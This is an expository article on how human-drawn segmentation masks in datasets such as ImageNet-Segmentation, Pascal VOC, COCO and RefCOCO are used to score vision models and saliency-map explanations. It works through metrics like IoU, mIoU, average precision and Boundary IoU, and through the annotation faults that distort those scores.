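# The limits of human-drawn segmentation masks as ground truth for vision models and their explanations

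## How an outline drawn by a person becomes a score for an explanation

Image segmentation is the task of assigning every pixel in an image to an object or region. It produces masks, each of which marks the pixels that belong to one thing, such as a dog. Annotators draw masks by hand, usually by clicking points around an outline or painting over an area, and researchers collect them into datasets to train and grade computer vision models. Researchers usually call the mask they grade against "ground truth". "Reference mask" is a safer term, because a hand-drawn outline can be wrong even though every prediction is graded against it.

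Researchers also use these masks to grade explanations. An explanation method takes a trained model and produces a saliency map, a heatmap that gives each pixel or patch a number for its importance to the model's output or its relation to a concept. No correct heatmap is available for a given network and photograph, so researchers often compare the map with a person's outline of the object and publish the overlap. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, call this kind of overlap an established measure of plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect or have marked. An outline of the object is not direct evidence of faithfulness, a separate property that means agreement with what the model relied on.

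In a photograph of a dog on grass, an annotator traces the dog and software fills the outline to make a reference mask of ones (dog) and zeros (everything else). Separately, a model processes the photograph and an explanation method computes the saliency map. If the model is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, the map starts out coarse. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of numbers. The evaluator stretches the grid to the size of the image, picks a threshold and marks every pixel above it. The marked pixels form a second mask, and the score is some count of where it agrees with the reference mask.

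Turning an outline into a score involves small decisions. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), the heatmaps had a separate value for each colour channel. Arras, Osman and Samek found no consensus on how to merge the channels, tried ten ways, and reported the best one for each explanation method.

### The ConceptAttention evaluation

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds saliency maps from Flux, a network that generates pictures from written prompts by removing noise step by step. The user supplies words such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the method carries a vector for each word through the network alongside the image patches, without letting the words alter the picture. At each layer, it takes the dot product of every patch's output vector with every word's output vector, then turns the results for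 each patch into shares that add up to one across the words. The dog map shows the share that "dog" receives at each patch, averaged over the last ten of the eighteen layers of this type. To map a real photograph, the researchers encode it, add noise up to about the middle of the generation process, and run the network from there.

They tested the maps on two sets of photographs with masks. ImageNet-Segmentation holds 4,276 images from 445 categories and goes back to Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari (2014), in *ImageNet Auto-annotation with Segmentation Propagation*. Most of its images show a single central object, which lets methods that produce only one map per image take part. The second set is a portion of Pascal VOC 2012, a benchmark with twenty object classes: 930 images that contain one class and background. (When Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability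 and Meta-Attributions*, reused the protocol, they counted 927 such images.)

Both tests use semantic segmentation, in which all pixels of a class share one mask, so two dogs lying side by side form a single region labelled "dog". Instance segmentation requires a separate mask for each dog. When each image has only one class, semantic segmentation only requires separating object pixels from background pixels.

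The evaluation assumes that the class is known. For a photograph of a Maltese dog, the researchers give the method the word "dog" (they shorten class names to fit into one token, the unit of text the model reads) and a fixed list of background words. The score therefore measures whether the method can locate a named object, without testing whether the model can identify it. The score also depends on the word list, because a patch's share for "dog" depends on which other words are included. Baniecki and colleagues added the other class names to the list, and ConceptAttention's mIoU (defined below) on single-object Pascal VOC images was 0.645, against 0.76 in the original paper. Their implementation differed in other details too, so the extra words may not explain the whole drop.

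Helbling and colleagues labeled patches with values above each map's mean as object and the rest as background. They compared the result with the reference mask using pixel accuracy, mean intersection over union and mean average precision.

### Counting pixels

Most of these scores come from four counts. For example, a dog might fill 30 pixels of a 100-pixel image. If a thresholded map marks 40 pixels and 24 of them lie on the dog, there are 24 true positives (TP), 16 false positives (FP, background marked as dog), 6 false negatives (FN, dog left unmarked) and 54 true negatives (TN).

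Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two masks agree:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all pixels = (24 + 54) / 100 = 0.78

Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. True negatives drop out:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 24 / 46 = 0.52

The Dice score, common in medical imaging, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas:

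Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 48 / 70 = 0.69

Dice is a fixed function of IoU, 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so for a single pair of masks it gives the same information as IoU, though its value is higher when the masks partly overlap. All three measures count a wrong pixel the same wherever it falls, so some evaluators add Boundary IoU, which is computed only near the contours.

Mean IoU, or mIoU, averages IoU over classes. Background often counts as one of the classes. It does so by default in TorchMetrics, a widely used software library, according to Lightning AI's *Mean Intersection over Union (mIoU)*, the documentation page for the measure. With one object class, the formula becomes

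mIoU = ½ (IoU of object + IoU of background)

The background IoU in the example is TN / (TN + FP + FN) = 54 / 76 = 0.71. Averaging it with the dog's IoU gives an mIoU of 0.62, ten points above the dog's IoU alone. Baniecki and colleagues give this two-class formula for their single-object test, and *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) also uses two classes, foreground and background. These definitions are not always written carefully. The second paper gives pixel accuracy as true positives divided by all pixels, which would turn the 0.78 above into 0.24 if "positive" means object.

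A second ambiguity is how to combine results across images. One can compute IoU for each image and average, or, as Baniecki and colleagues do, add up the intersection and union pixel counts over all images and divide once. Suppose one image contains a dog of 50 pixels and the map marks exactly those pixels, while another contains a dog of 5 pixels and the map marks 5 pixels elsewhere. The per-image average is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50. The pooled IoU is 50 / 60 = 0.83, because the large dog accounts for most of the pixels.

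### What a score of 0.35 can mean

Including the background in the average gives credit to predictions that contain no information about the object. The table compares the worked example with four crude masks for the same image, where a dog fills 30% of the area. The coin-toss row shows expected values.

| Prediction | Accuracy | IoU of dog | IoU of background | Two-class mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
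| Worked example (40 marked, 24 correct) | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Six pixels on the dog's face, nothing else | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| All background | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Each pixel by coin toss | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| All dog | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

An empty mask labels every pixel as background, which is wrong only for the 30 dog pixels, so its background IoU is 70 / 100. Its dog IoU is zero, and the mean of the two is 0.35. In general, an empty mask scores (1 − f) / 2, where f is the share of the image the object fills, so it scores 0.45 for a bird that fills a tenth of the image. The coin toss marks 15 dog pixels and 35 background pixels as dog on average, which gives an IoU of 15 / 65 for the dog and 35 / 85 for the background, with a mean of 0.32.

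The useful range of two-class mIoU starts at about a third, though the exact point depends on the size of the objects. Helbling and colleagues warn that accuracy alone is insufficient because their data are highly imbalanced, and they consider mIoU significantly better. It is better, but half of the average is the background IoU, which brings back some of the same imbalance. Guillaumin and colleagues, whose masks they used, had reported both accuracy and the IoU of the foreground alone.

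*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) reports that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 51.09% accuracy and 32.89% mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation. Labelling each pixel by coin toss gives an expected accuracy of 50%, whatever the size of the object, and an expected mIoU between 25% and 33%. By these measures LRP's masks were about as good as noise, so the 32.89% does not mean that the method found a third of each object.

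### The threshold, and scores that do without one

Cutting a map at its mean looks neutral, but it builds in an assumption about how the map spreads its values. Go back to the dog that fills 30 of 100 patches. Let the background patches score 0, six patches on the face score 1, and the other 24 dog patches score 0.3. The mean is 0.132, every dog patch clears it, and the IoU is 1. Now lower those 24 patches to 0.05. The mean falls to 0.072, only the face survives, and the IoU drops to 0.20. Both maps rank every dog patch above every background patch. The second merely has a higher peak relative to the rest. (Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 first, as Baniecki and colleagues do, changes nothing here, because the mean moves with the values.)

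The evaluation in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) instead keeps the top 60% of entries in each attention map. Every mask then covers 60% of the image, so if the object fills only 30%, even a perfect ranking cannot exceed an IoU of 0.5. The evaluation also picks, for each class, the attention map that best fits the reference mask, which raises scores. An mIoU from this procedure is therefore not directly comparable to one from a cut at the mean.

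Average precision needs no threshold. It ranks all pixels by saliency and computes precision (the share of pixels so far that lie on the object) and recall (the share of the object covered so far) at each rank. It then sums the precisions, each weighted by the gain in recall at that rank. If an object has two pixels, ranked first and third out of five, the precisions at those ranks are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83. The "mAP" column in papers on saliency maps reports a mean of such values. Baniecki and colleagues compute average precision twice per image, once for the object and once, with the map inverted, for the background, and average the two. Under that rule, a random ranking scores about 50% regardless of the object's size, which is close to the 55.68% that LRP scored in Chefer and colleagues' test.

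Mask AP, used in instance segmentation, ranks objects instead of pixels. A detector outputs candidate masks with confidence values. A candidate counts as correct if its IoU with a reference object that hasn't already been matched reaches some threshold, often 0.5. Say an image contains two dogs and the detector outputs three masks. In order of confidence, their IoUs with the dog they fit best are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first and third masks fit different dogs. At a threshold of 0.5, the first and third are correct, and Mask AP is again 0.83. At a threshold of 0.75, only the first is correct, so recall never exceeds one half and Mask AP falls to 0.5. Benchmarks commonly average over several thresholds. At any one threshold, a small error in a reference outline can leave the detector's score unchanged or lose it credit for an entire object, depending on whether the error moves the IoU below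 the threshold.

Two further localisation scores, as researchers call measures of how well a saliency map falls inside a reference mask, leave the map uncut. The pointing game checks only whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies on the object:

pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

With 41 hits in 50 images the score is 0.82. Arras and colleagues note an embarrassment here: a baseline that always points at the centre of the image already does well, since photographers tend to put things there. Relevance mass accuracy, which they introduced, is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the mask:

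mass accuracy = sum of values inside the mask / sum of all values

If 35 of a map's 50 units of relevance fall on the dog, the score is 0.70. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores f, the object's share of the image, which is 0.30 in the running example.

The choice between IoU and mass accuracy is partly a choice about what a good explanation looks like. A map that puts all its weight on six pixels of the dog's face has a mass accuracy of 1 and an IoU of 0.20. Arras and colleagues designed mass accuracy with such maps in mind, because IoU is highest for maps that cover the object's entire surface, while a classifier may need only part of it. Geiger and colleagues report the complement, the share of attribution outside the mask, for Integrated Gradients, a method that explains a prediction by comparing the input with a neutral one. On chest X-rays, 92% of the attribution fell outside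 the annotated region when the neutral input was an all-black image, and 85% when it was a generated healthy X-ray. The second result is better, but whether 8% or 15% inside the region is a lot depends on how much of the X-ray the region covers.

### Where the protocol came from

Helbling and colleagues took most of this procedure from earlier work. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues computed a patch map for an image classifier, enlarged it by interpolation, thresholded it at the mean, and compared it with ImageNet-Segmentation by accuracy, mIoU and mAP. They described this test as a generalisation of the pointing game, and also ran a second test that deletes pixels in order of importance and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied the segmentation test to CLIP,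 a model that matches images with text, and called it a standard protocol. According to *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), segmentation work based on interpretability has concentrated on ImageNet-Segmentation. The ConceptAttention paper omits the deletion test and bases its quantitative case on segmentation masks alone, so errors in the masks matter more than they did in 2020.

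ConceptAttention almost certainly reuses earlier results as well as the earlier procedure. Its table lists six older methods under the label "CLIP ViT", and all eighteen of their ImageNet-Segmentation figures match Chefer and colleagues' results to the second decimal. Chefer and colleagues had run ViT-base, an image classifier, not CLIP, so rows with the same dataset, metric and label can describe different networks. This affects the ranking. In the ConceptAttention table, Chefer and colleagues' own method has an mIoU of 61.95%, ahead of Gandelsman and colleagues' method at 54.50%. When Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two on CLIP, the order was reversed, with Chefer and colleagues' method at 47.47% and Gandelsman and colleagues' at 54.50%. ConceptAttention has the highest score either way.

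### The dog's neck

Helbling and colleagues also looked at individual maps. They write that the examples show both the ambiguity of segmenting without training for the task and "the limitations of human data annotation". In their example, the annotation of a dog includes an area between the ears and the body that their map leaves out. In the caption to the same figure, they suggest that their maps are sometimes better than the ground truth.

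This may well be true of some images, but the example does not establish that. The text calls the disputed area a "part of the dog". If it is, the annotator was right to include it and the map wrongly omits it. If the phrase refers to a patch of background visible between the ear and body, the annotator was wrong to include it and the map is the better outline. The area may also have scored fairly high but still below the mean, like the 24 patches in the example above, in which case the threshold caused the gap in the map.

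Suppose an annotator's mask of a dog covers 30 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and 2 of those pixels are grass. A map that marks exactly the 28 dog pixels would get an IoU of 28 / 30 for the dog and 70 / 72 for the background, which gives an mIoU of 0.95. If every mask in the dataset had an error of that size, a perfect method would lose about five points. ConceptAttention's reported mIoU of 71.04% on ImageNet-Segmentation is 29 points below the maximum. Annotation mistakes like this one could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it, unless the masks are much worse than in this example.

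Testing the claim that the maps are more accurate than the original masks would require new masks for a random sample of the images, drawn more carefully by people who have not seen the maps. If the maps match the new masks better than the original masks do, the claim holds for that sample. Examples that the method's developers chose for a figure cannot show how often this happens.

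## How masks are drawn, and which objects and parts go wrong

Whether an annotator was right to include a patch near a dog's neck depends partly on the instructions and the drawing tool. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes step by step how workers labeled COCO (Common Objects in Context), a standard benchmark for detecting and segmenting objects in everyday photographs. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, spent more than 70,000 hours labeling 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images.

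### How workers annotated COCO

Workers first listed the kinds of objects in each image. The interface grouped 91 categories, such as dog, chair and banana, under 11 broader headings, and a worker who saw a dog dragged a dog icon onto the animal. Eight workers did this for each image, and one vote was enough to record a category. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each worker has at least an even chance of noticing an object, all eight will miss it at most 0.5⁸ = 0.4% of the time. If the object is inconspicuous and each worker has only a one-in-five chance of noticing it, all eight will miss it 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time. The one-vote rule also allowed an armchair to be recorded as both a chair and a couch.

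The 2014 release has no masks for 11 of the 91 categories, so objects in those categories count as background. The researchers left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many, mirrors and windows because they were ambiguous, and plates because they were confused with bowls.

Next, workers placed a cross on every object of a given category, up to ten per image, using a magnifier for small ones. Eight workers again marked each image, so two crosses might mark the same banana or neighbouring ones. Lin and colleagues resolved this by posting the drawing tasks one after another and skipping any cross that already lay inside a finished mask. This saves work, but if a worker outlines a whole bunch as one banana, the crosses on the other bananas fall inside that outline and no one is asked to draw them separately.

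A single worker drew each mask by clicking points around the object, which the software joined into a polygon. A thousand masks took a little over 22 hours, or about 80 seconds each. Most workers at first drew only coarse outlines, so the researchers added a training task for every category. About a third of workers passed. The tool also had no way to erase the inside of a polygon, as Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, so a worker could not leave the hole in a mug's handle out of the mask.

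Other workers then looked over the masks in grids of 64 and picked out the poor ones. Each grid included four masks known to be bad, and a checker had to catch at least three of them. A mask passed if its first three checkers all accepted it. If any of them objected, two more checkers voted, and the mask needed four votes out of five. Suppose each checker independently spots a certain fault 30% of the time. The chance that the mask passes is

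0.7³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.56

If checkers spot the fault 75% of the time, the chance falls to 2%. The check was good at removing glaring mistakes but much weaker on subtle ones. It could not catch an object with no mask, because there was nothing to vote on. Rejected masks were redrawn with the same tool.

The last step dealt with crowds. Where an image held more than ten objects of one category, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them and painted over the rest as a single "crowd" region, which COCO's scoring ignores. Any leftover objects they failed to paint became background, so a detector loses points for finding them. The paint could also cover too much. *COCONut*, a relabelling of COCO by Deng, Yu and colleagues, shows a COCO mask for a crowd of people that extends into the playing field.

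### The faults in the finished masks

Singh and colleagues looked through thousands of masks in COCO 2017 and listed the recurring faults. Coarse edges affect nearly all the masks. The table lists the other faults, with figures for the validation set, whose 36,781 masks researchers commonly use for testing. Most of the figures come from comparing it with COCO-ReM, Singh and colleagues' corrected version.

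| Fault | Typical objects | Likely cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes filled in | Scissors, cups | No eraser in the drawing tool | About 2,000 corrected masks have holes |
| Covering objects sometimes included, sometimes left out | Televisions, dining tables, beds | Unclear instructions, no eraser | No count |
| Objects missing or merged | Bananas, apples, books, chairs | Skipped crosses, lenient checking | 3,908 more masks after correction |
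| One object with two labels | Armchairs, calves, duffel bags | No comparison across categories | 410 pairs of masks |

The 2,000 masks with holes make up about one in twenty of the corrected set.

Objects that stand in front of other objects caused more confusion. Some COCO masks of a television run straight through the figurines in front of it, while others go around them. Singh and colleagues accept either convention and object only to the mixture. In *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) compared COCO with a second set of masks from their own employer, the annotation company Sama, and concluded that COCO systematically avoids drawing around whatever covers an object. In one photograph of a person wearing a tie, Sama's annotators cut the tie out of the person's mask and COCO's did not.

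These conventions affect how explanations are scored. A saliency map for "dining table" may be brightest on the plates. Those pixels count as correct if the annotator included the plates in the table's mask and as wrong if the annotator drew around them, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

The count of missing and merged objects is a net figure, because Singh and colleagues also removed some masks. Most of the masks they added were for fruit and things that people photograph in rows or piles, such as books on a shelf or chairs in a stadium. Deng and colleagues found the same weakness when they relabelled COCO's validation images and treated the old masks as predictions of the new ones. The false-negative rate was around 0.8 for bananas, carrots and apples. This rate includes merged objects as well as overlooked ones, because a single outline around a bunch of bananas cannot match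 the separate outlines of each banana.

The validation set contains 410 pairs of masks that overlap with an IoU above 0.8, usually because two workers gave the same object different names. The masks in these pairs make up about 2% of the set. If an armchair has one mask labeled "chair" and another labeled "couch", a detector that outlines it perfectly and calls it a chair matches the first mask but is counted as missing a couch.

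Merging several objects into one outline matters less in semantic segmentation, the task in the ConceptAttention tests, than in instance segmentation. Five bananas inside one outline make the same foreground as five separate outlines, apart from any gaps between them. But a banana with no outline counts as background, so a map that highlights it loses points. Filled holes and inconsistent treatment of covering objects affect both semantic and instance segmentation tests.

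### Why more images do not fix these errors

Any wrong pixel in a reference mask counts against a correct prediction. Random errors move the outline outward in some places and inward in others, so they give a model no pattern to copy. But most of the faults in the table are systematic, meaning they distort mask after mask in the same way. For example, filling in a hole always adds background to the object.

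A pair of scissors might cover 1,000 pixels, with another 200 pixels of tabletop visible through the handles. The annotator's polygon covers all 1,200. A model that correctly excludes the tabletop gets an IoU of 1,000 / 1,200 = 0.83, while a model that includes it gets 1. Adding ten thousand more pairs of scissors annotated the same way would make the result look more certain, but the worse mask would still score 17 points higher.

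Models learn these drawing habits along with what the objects look like. Singh and colleagues took four detectors trained on COCO's original masks and scored them on the corrected ones. The scores rose in 69 of 80 categories and fell in 11, including scissors, doughnuts, beds and dining tables. The detectors' predicted masks covered the holes in scissors and the things on top of dining tables. The dining table predictions also suggest that annotators included the dishes often enough for the detectors to learn to do the same, even if the annotators were not consistent.

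Zimmermann and colleagues describe a second bias, in how tightly the outlines are drawn. Among the roughly 310,000 pairs of masks they could match confidently, COCO's polygons were on average looser than Sama's. Zimmermann and colleagues note that loose and tight outlines might cancel out if the errors averaged zero, but that larger networks may learn to fit a bias in the contours and score well because of it. Some of the difference in tightness comes from the instructions, since Sama told its annotators to capture as little background as possible. The researchers decline to call either dataset better.

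### The masks used to grade explanations

Tests of saliency maps use ImageNet-Segmentation, Pascal VOC and ADE20K more often than COCO. COCO's error rates may not apply to these datasets, because their images, categories and histories are different.

ImageNet-Segmentation comes from *ImageNet Auto-annotation with Segmentation Propagation*, a project to add masks to ImageNet automatically. The dataset has 6,225 segmentations, according to *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, and they mark only foreground and background. The question of merging therefore doesn't arise, but the masks depend heavily on what the annotator took to be foreground. If a photograph labelled "dog" also shows the dog's owner, a mask with two values cannot record that the owner is a separate object. The replication's dataset section gives the counts and describes the masks as ground truth,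 but omits who drew them, which tool they used and how well annotators agreed. This gives readers little help in telling whether a low score reflects the method or the masks.

Masks used under the name Pascal VOC can come from different groups. *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation For Recognition and By Recognition* (2022), for example, tests on the benchmark's 1,449 validation images but trains on an enlarged set of 10,582 images that another group published in 2011. A model can therefore learn one group's drawing habits and be tested on another's. Pascal VOC's scenes are simpler than COCO's. Lin and colleagues count 2.3 objects per image in Pascal VOC against 7.7 in COCO, and more than 60% of its images contain a single category, compared with 10% in COCO. Having fewer objects should mean fewer forgotten fruit and badly painted crowds, but it doesn't prevent annotators from filling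 in a bicycle frame or drawing a person through a tie.

ADE20K has 150 categories and more crowded scenes, with 20,210 training images and 2,000 for validation. It has one set of masks for instance segmentation, another for semantic segmentation, and a third for panoptic segmentation, which combines the two tasks. Deng and colleagues report that people annotated the first two sets separately and that the panoptic masks were made by merging them. They describe the resulting inconsistencies as minor, but two papers that report scores on ADE20K may still have used slightly different outlines for the same chair.

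Merging separately made annotations can introduce errors, as in COCO's panoptic masks. Different groups of people annotated the countable objects and the background regions, and the background annotations started from superpixels, small patches that software forms by grouping similar pixels. Deng and colleagues found blankets and pillows broken into many small, isolated pieces. A model trained on these masks also predicted a small, isolated piece.

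### How RefCOCO inherited COCO's masks

Researchers rarely draw new masks when they can reuse existing ones. RefCOCO is a benchmark in which a model reads a phrase such as "far left person" and must outline the object it describes. The benchmark pairs these phrases with COCO's images and polygon masks, so any errors in those masks carry over. *Position Is All You Need* (2026), one of many papers that still test on RefCOCO, lists 142,209 phrases for 50,000 objects, or nearly three per object. If each phrase counts as a separate test, one bad mask can lower the score three times.

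The phrases introduced further errors. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked the validation and test sets by hand. They found labelling errors in 14% of entries in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+, whose phrases avoid location words, and 5% in RefCOCOg, whose phrases are longer. These errors include typos, phrases that do not fit the object and inaccurate bounding boxes. The rates do not measure mask quality, so the faults inherited from COCO are additional.

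In *Moondream Segmentation*, Reid (2026), who works for the company that develops the Moondream model, had a group of models redraw the masks in RefCOCO's validation set and kept only the results with high confidence. This removed 47% of the objects, for what Reid calls "unrecoverable mask quality". Models can also lack confidence because an object is small, blurred or half hidden, and no person drew a fresh set of outlines for comparison, so the 47% doesn't measure how many of COCO's outlines are bad.

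Five of the seven systems Reid tested scored higher on the new set than on the old one. Moondream itself went from 80.2% to 87.6%, measured by IoU pooled over all samples. LISA and Text4Seg, two older systems, scored lower. Better outlines probably explain some of the gains, but the new set also leaves out nearly half the objects, and these may well have been the hard ones. Scoring the systems against both the old and new masks, using only the objects kept in the new set, would separate the two effects.

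Individual images provide more direct evidence of harm. In *Conversational Image Segmentation*, Sahoo and Gkioxari (2026) show examples from the RefCOCO family in which their model outlines a sensible region but gets a low score because the reference mask is incomplete, includes something irrelevant or has a poor boundary. They chose these themselves, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Their own benchmark is also affected, because 493 of its 1,687 samples start from COCO's human-drawn masks. People checked each sample but could only accept or reject it, so they had to either keep a slightly faulty mask unchanged or discard the whole sample.

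*Towards Unified Referring Expression Segmentation Across Omni-Level Visual Target Granularities* (2025) describes how 30 annotators made 26,000 part masks for RefCOCOm, a benchmark that tests whether models can find parts of objects. The annotators split RefCOCO's existing object masks, starting from a segmentation model's suggestions, and the researchers spot-checked the work at three stages. But splitting a mask can't restore what the original left out, so if a COCO worker omitted a dog's tail in 2014, the tail will be missing from the part masks too.

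Even attempts to correct COCO's masks started from the old ones. Sama's annotators worked on images showing COCO's masks, which they could keep, change or delete. Singh and colleagues used points sampled from the old masks to tell a segmentation model where each object was. For six categories, including scissors, bowls and dining tables, this produced so many poor masks that they dropped the points and gave the model only a box around each object. The masks were probably poor because some of the points meant to mark the table lay on the cutlery.

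## Coarse boundaries and what they do to a score

Filling in holes and merging several bananas into one mask affect particular kinds of object, but nearly every mask in COCO has coarse edges. The number of points that a given error in the outline takes off a score can be calculated from geometry.

### Straight lines around curved objects

Singh and colleagues call coarse boundaries a natural consequence of joining an annotator's clicks with straight lines. On a round plate with a radius of 50 pixels, eight evenly spaced clicks exactly on the rim make an octagon that covers 90% of the plate. The middle of each side is 3.8 pixels inside the rim. A perfect prediction of the plate would score an IoU of 0.90 against that octagon. Sixteen clicks cover 97% and reduce the gap to 1 pixel. On a smooth curve, doubling the number of clicks cuts the gap to about a quarter of its size.

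COCO's masks average about 25 points per object, while Sama's redrawn masks average about 37, or roughly 1.5 times as many. *Re-Annotating MS-COCO, an Exploration of Pixel Tolerance* (Pasquero and Zimmermann, 2023) gives the totals behind these averages, which are 22.7 million points on 897,000 objects in COCO and 41.6 million on 1.1 million objects in Sama's version. Sama's total is 1.8 times as large, but much of the increase comes from extra objects.

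Outlining the plate with twenty-five well-placed clicks would lower its IoU by only one point. A cyclist is harder to outline because every bend needs its own click. If the annotator skips the click at the elbow, the line cuts off part of the arm, and if they skip the one between the arm and the waist, it takes in some background.

Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, had two experts redraw 100 objects from COCO in professional image-editing software. To compare the detail in the two sets of masks, they divided each outline's length by the square root of the area inside it. This ratio is 3.5 for a circle and 4 for a square, and it rises as a shape gets more intricate. The average was between 5.6 and 6.0 for COCO's masks and between 6.9 and 7.8 for the experts' masks of the same objects (95% confidence intervals).

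Zimmermann and colleagues found that COCO's outlines are looser on average than Sama's. Clicking exactly on the edge of a rounded object would make the mask too small, because the straight lines between clicks cut inside the curve. Many COCO annotators must therefore have clicked outside the object or drawn lines across its hollows.

### The cost of two pixels

Suppose an object is a square with sides of s pixels, and an annotator draws it δ pixels too small on every side. The drawn square has sides of s − 2δ and lies wholly inside the true one, so the area they share is the drawn square and the area they cover together is the true square:

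IoU = (s − 2δ)² / s² = (1 − 2δ/s)²

A 2-pixel boundary error gives an IoU of 0.77 for a square 32 pixels wide, 0.92 for one 96 pixels wide and 0.97 for one 300 pixels wide. As an object gets larger, its area grows faster than the length of its outline, so the same error lowers the IoU less.

For small errors, the loss is roughly δ times the length of the outline, divided by the area, so an intricate object loses more than a square of the same area. An object with the area of a 96-pixel square but an outline as intricate as those the experts drew (a ratio of about 7) would score about 0.85 with a 2-pixel error, compared with 0.92 for the square. Thin parts lose even more. An arm 10 pixels wide, drawn 2 pixels too narrow on each side, loses 40% of its area.

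The direction of the error has little effect on how much the score drops. If the outline strays 2 pixels outward along half of the contour and 2 pixels inward along the rest, the 96-pixel square again gets 0.92, even though the outline encloses the correct total area.

Mask AP falls in steps as these losses grow, because COCO's standard version averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. A detector that outlines every object perfectly, but is graded against masks 2 pixels too small on every side, would clear six of the ten thresholds on 32-pixel squares, for a Mask AP of 60%. It would clear nine on 96-pixel squares and all ten on 300-pixel squares.

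Real masks also agree less on small objects. When Zimmermann and colleagues treated COCO's masks as predictions and scored them against Sama's, Mask AP was 25% for small objects, 67% for large ones and 41% overall. Differences in outline explain only part of the disagreement. Even at the most lenient IoU threshold, 0.50, the overall score was only 62%, probably because each set contains objects that the other lacks or divides differently.

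### Boundary IoU

Ordinary IoU, or Mask IoU, can give a large object a high score despite a sloppy outline, because the interior supplies most of the pixels. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, proposed a measure that leaves the deep interior out. For a reference mask G and a prediction P, let G_d and P_d be the pixels within a distance d of each mask's contour. Then

Boundary IoU = |(G_d ∩ G) ∩ (P_d ∩ P)| / |(G_d ∩ G) ∪ (P_d ∩ P)|

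One keeps only the part of each mask within d pixels of its own contour and computes the IoU of the two strips.

Cheng and colleagues set d to 2% of the image's diagonal. A 640 × 480 image has a diagonal of 800 pixels, so the strip is 16 pixels wide. They chose this width by comparing masks that two experts had drawn independently for the same objects. At 2%, the median Boundary IoU between the experts exceeded 0.9, so ordinary differences between careful annotators lower the score only slightly. For Cityscapes, a set of sharper street photographs, they suggest 0.5%.

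For the square drawn δ pixels too small, the formula reduces to something simple. As long as the square is wider than 2(d + δ), its size cancels out:

Boundary IoU = (d − δ) / (d + δ)

With d = 16 and δ = 2, this is 14 / 18 = 0.78. Below that size the strips start to fill the square, and at 32 pixels they cover it completely, so Boundary IoU equals Mask IoU.

| Side of square | Mask IoU, 2-pixel error | Boundary IoU, 2-pixel error |
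|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 96 pixels | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 300 pixels | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Cheng and colleagues give a real example in which two annotators separately outlined a fridge and a wing with less than a hundredth of the fridge's area. The two annotators' outlines differed by similar distances on both objects. Mask IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing, while Boundary IoU was 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

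They also tested how sensitive each measure is to blurred boundaries. They shrank every COCO mask to 28 × 28, a common output size for detectors, enlarged it again and scored the result against the original. For objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels, Mask AP was 95.0%, while Boundary AP, which requires both Mask IoU and Boundary IoU to reach the threshold, was 73.0%.

Boundary IoU can miss errors in an object's interior. A ring d pixels thick gets a perfect score against a solid disc of the same outer size, and so could a saliency map that highlights only the rim of a plate. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smaller of Mask IoU and Boundary IoU.

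### COCO's outlines against LVIS's

LVIS is a second set of masks for COCO's photographs, with more than a thousand categories, and its annotators worked to a stricter standard. Gupta and colleagues monitored how many points each annotator placed per polygon and gave more work to the reliable ones. Up to five checkers rated each mask, and four had to approve it. Annotators redrew rejected masks up to four times. Comparison with the experts' outlines suggests that this worked. On samples of 100 objects from each dataset, COCO's masks had a mean IoU of 0.83 to 0.87 with those outlines, and LVIS's had 0.90 to 0.92.

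Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, used LVIS to audit COCO. They have since rewritten the June 2024 paper, and the figures here come from the November 2026 version. Across 24,809 shared images, they found 57,962 pairs of masks in which both datasets had outlined the same object under the same class. The mean Mask IoU was 0.823 and the mean Boundary IoU was 0.730. For 47.0% of the masks, Boundary IoU was below 0.75.

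A further 24.6% of the LVIS objects had no counterpart in COCO. This figure measures missing objects, not outline quality, and some are probably missing because COCO covers crowds with a single mask.

The results go in opposite directions for small objects (area below 32 × 32 pixels) and large objects (at least 96 × 96 pixels).

| Objects | Mean Mask IoU | Mean Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.769 | 0.768 |
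| Large | 0.879 | 0.632 |

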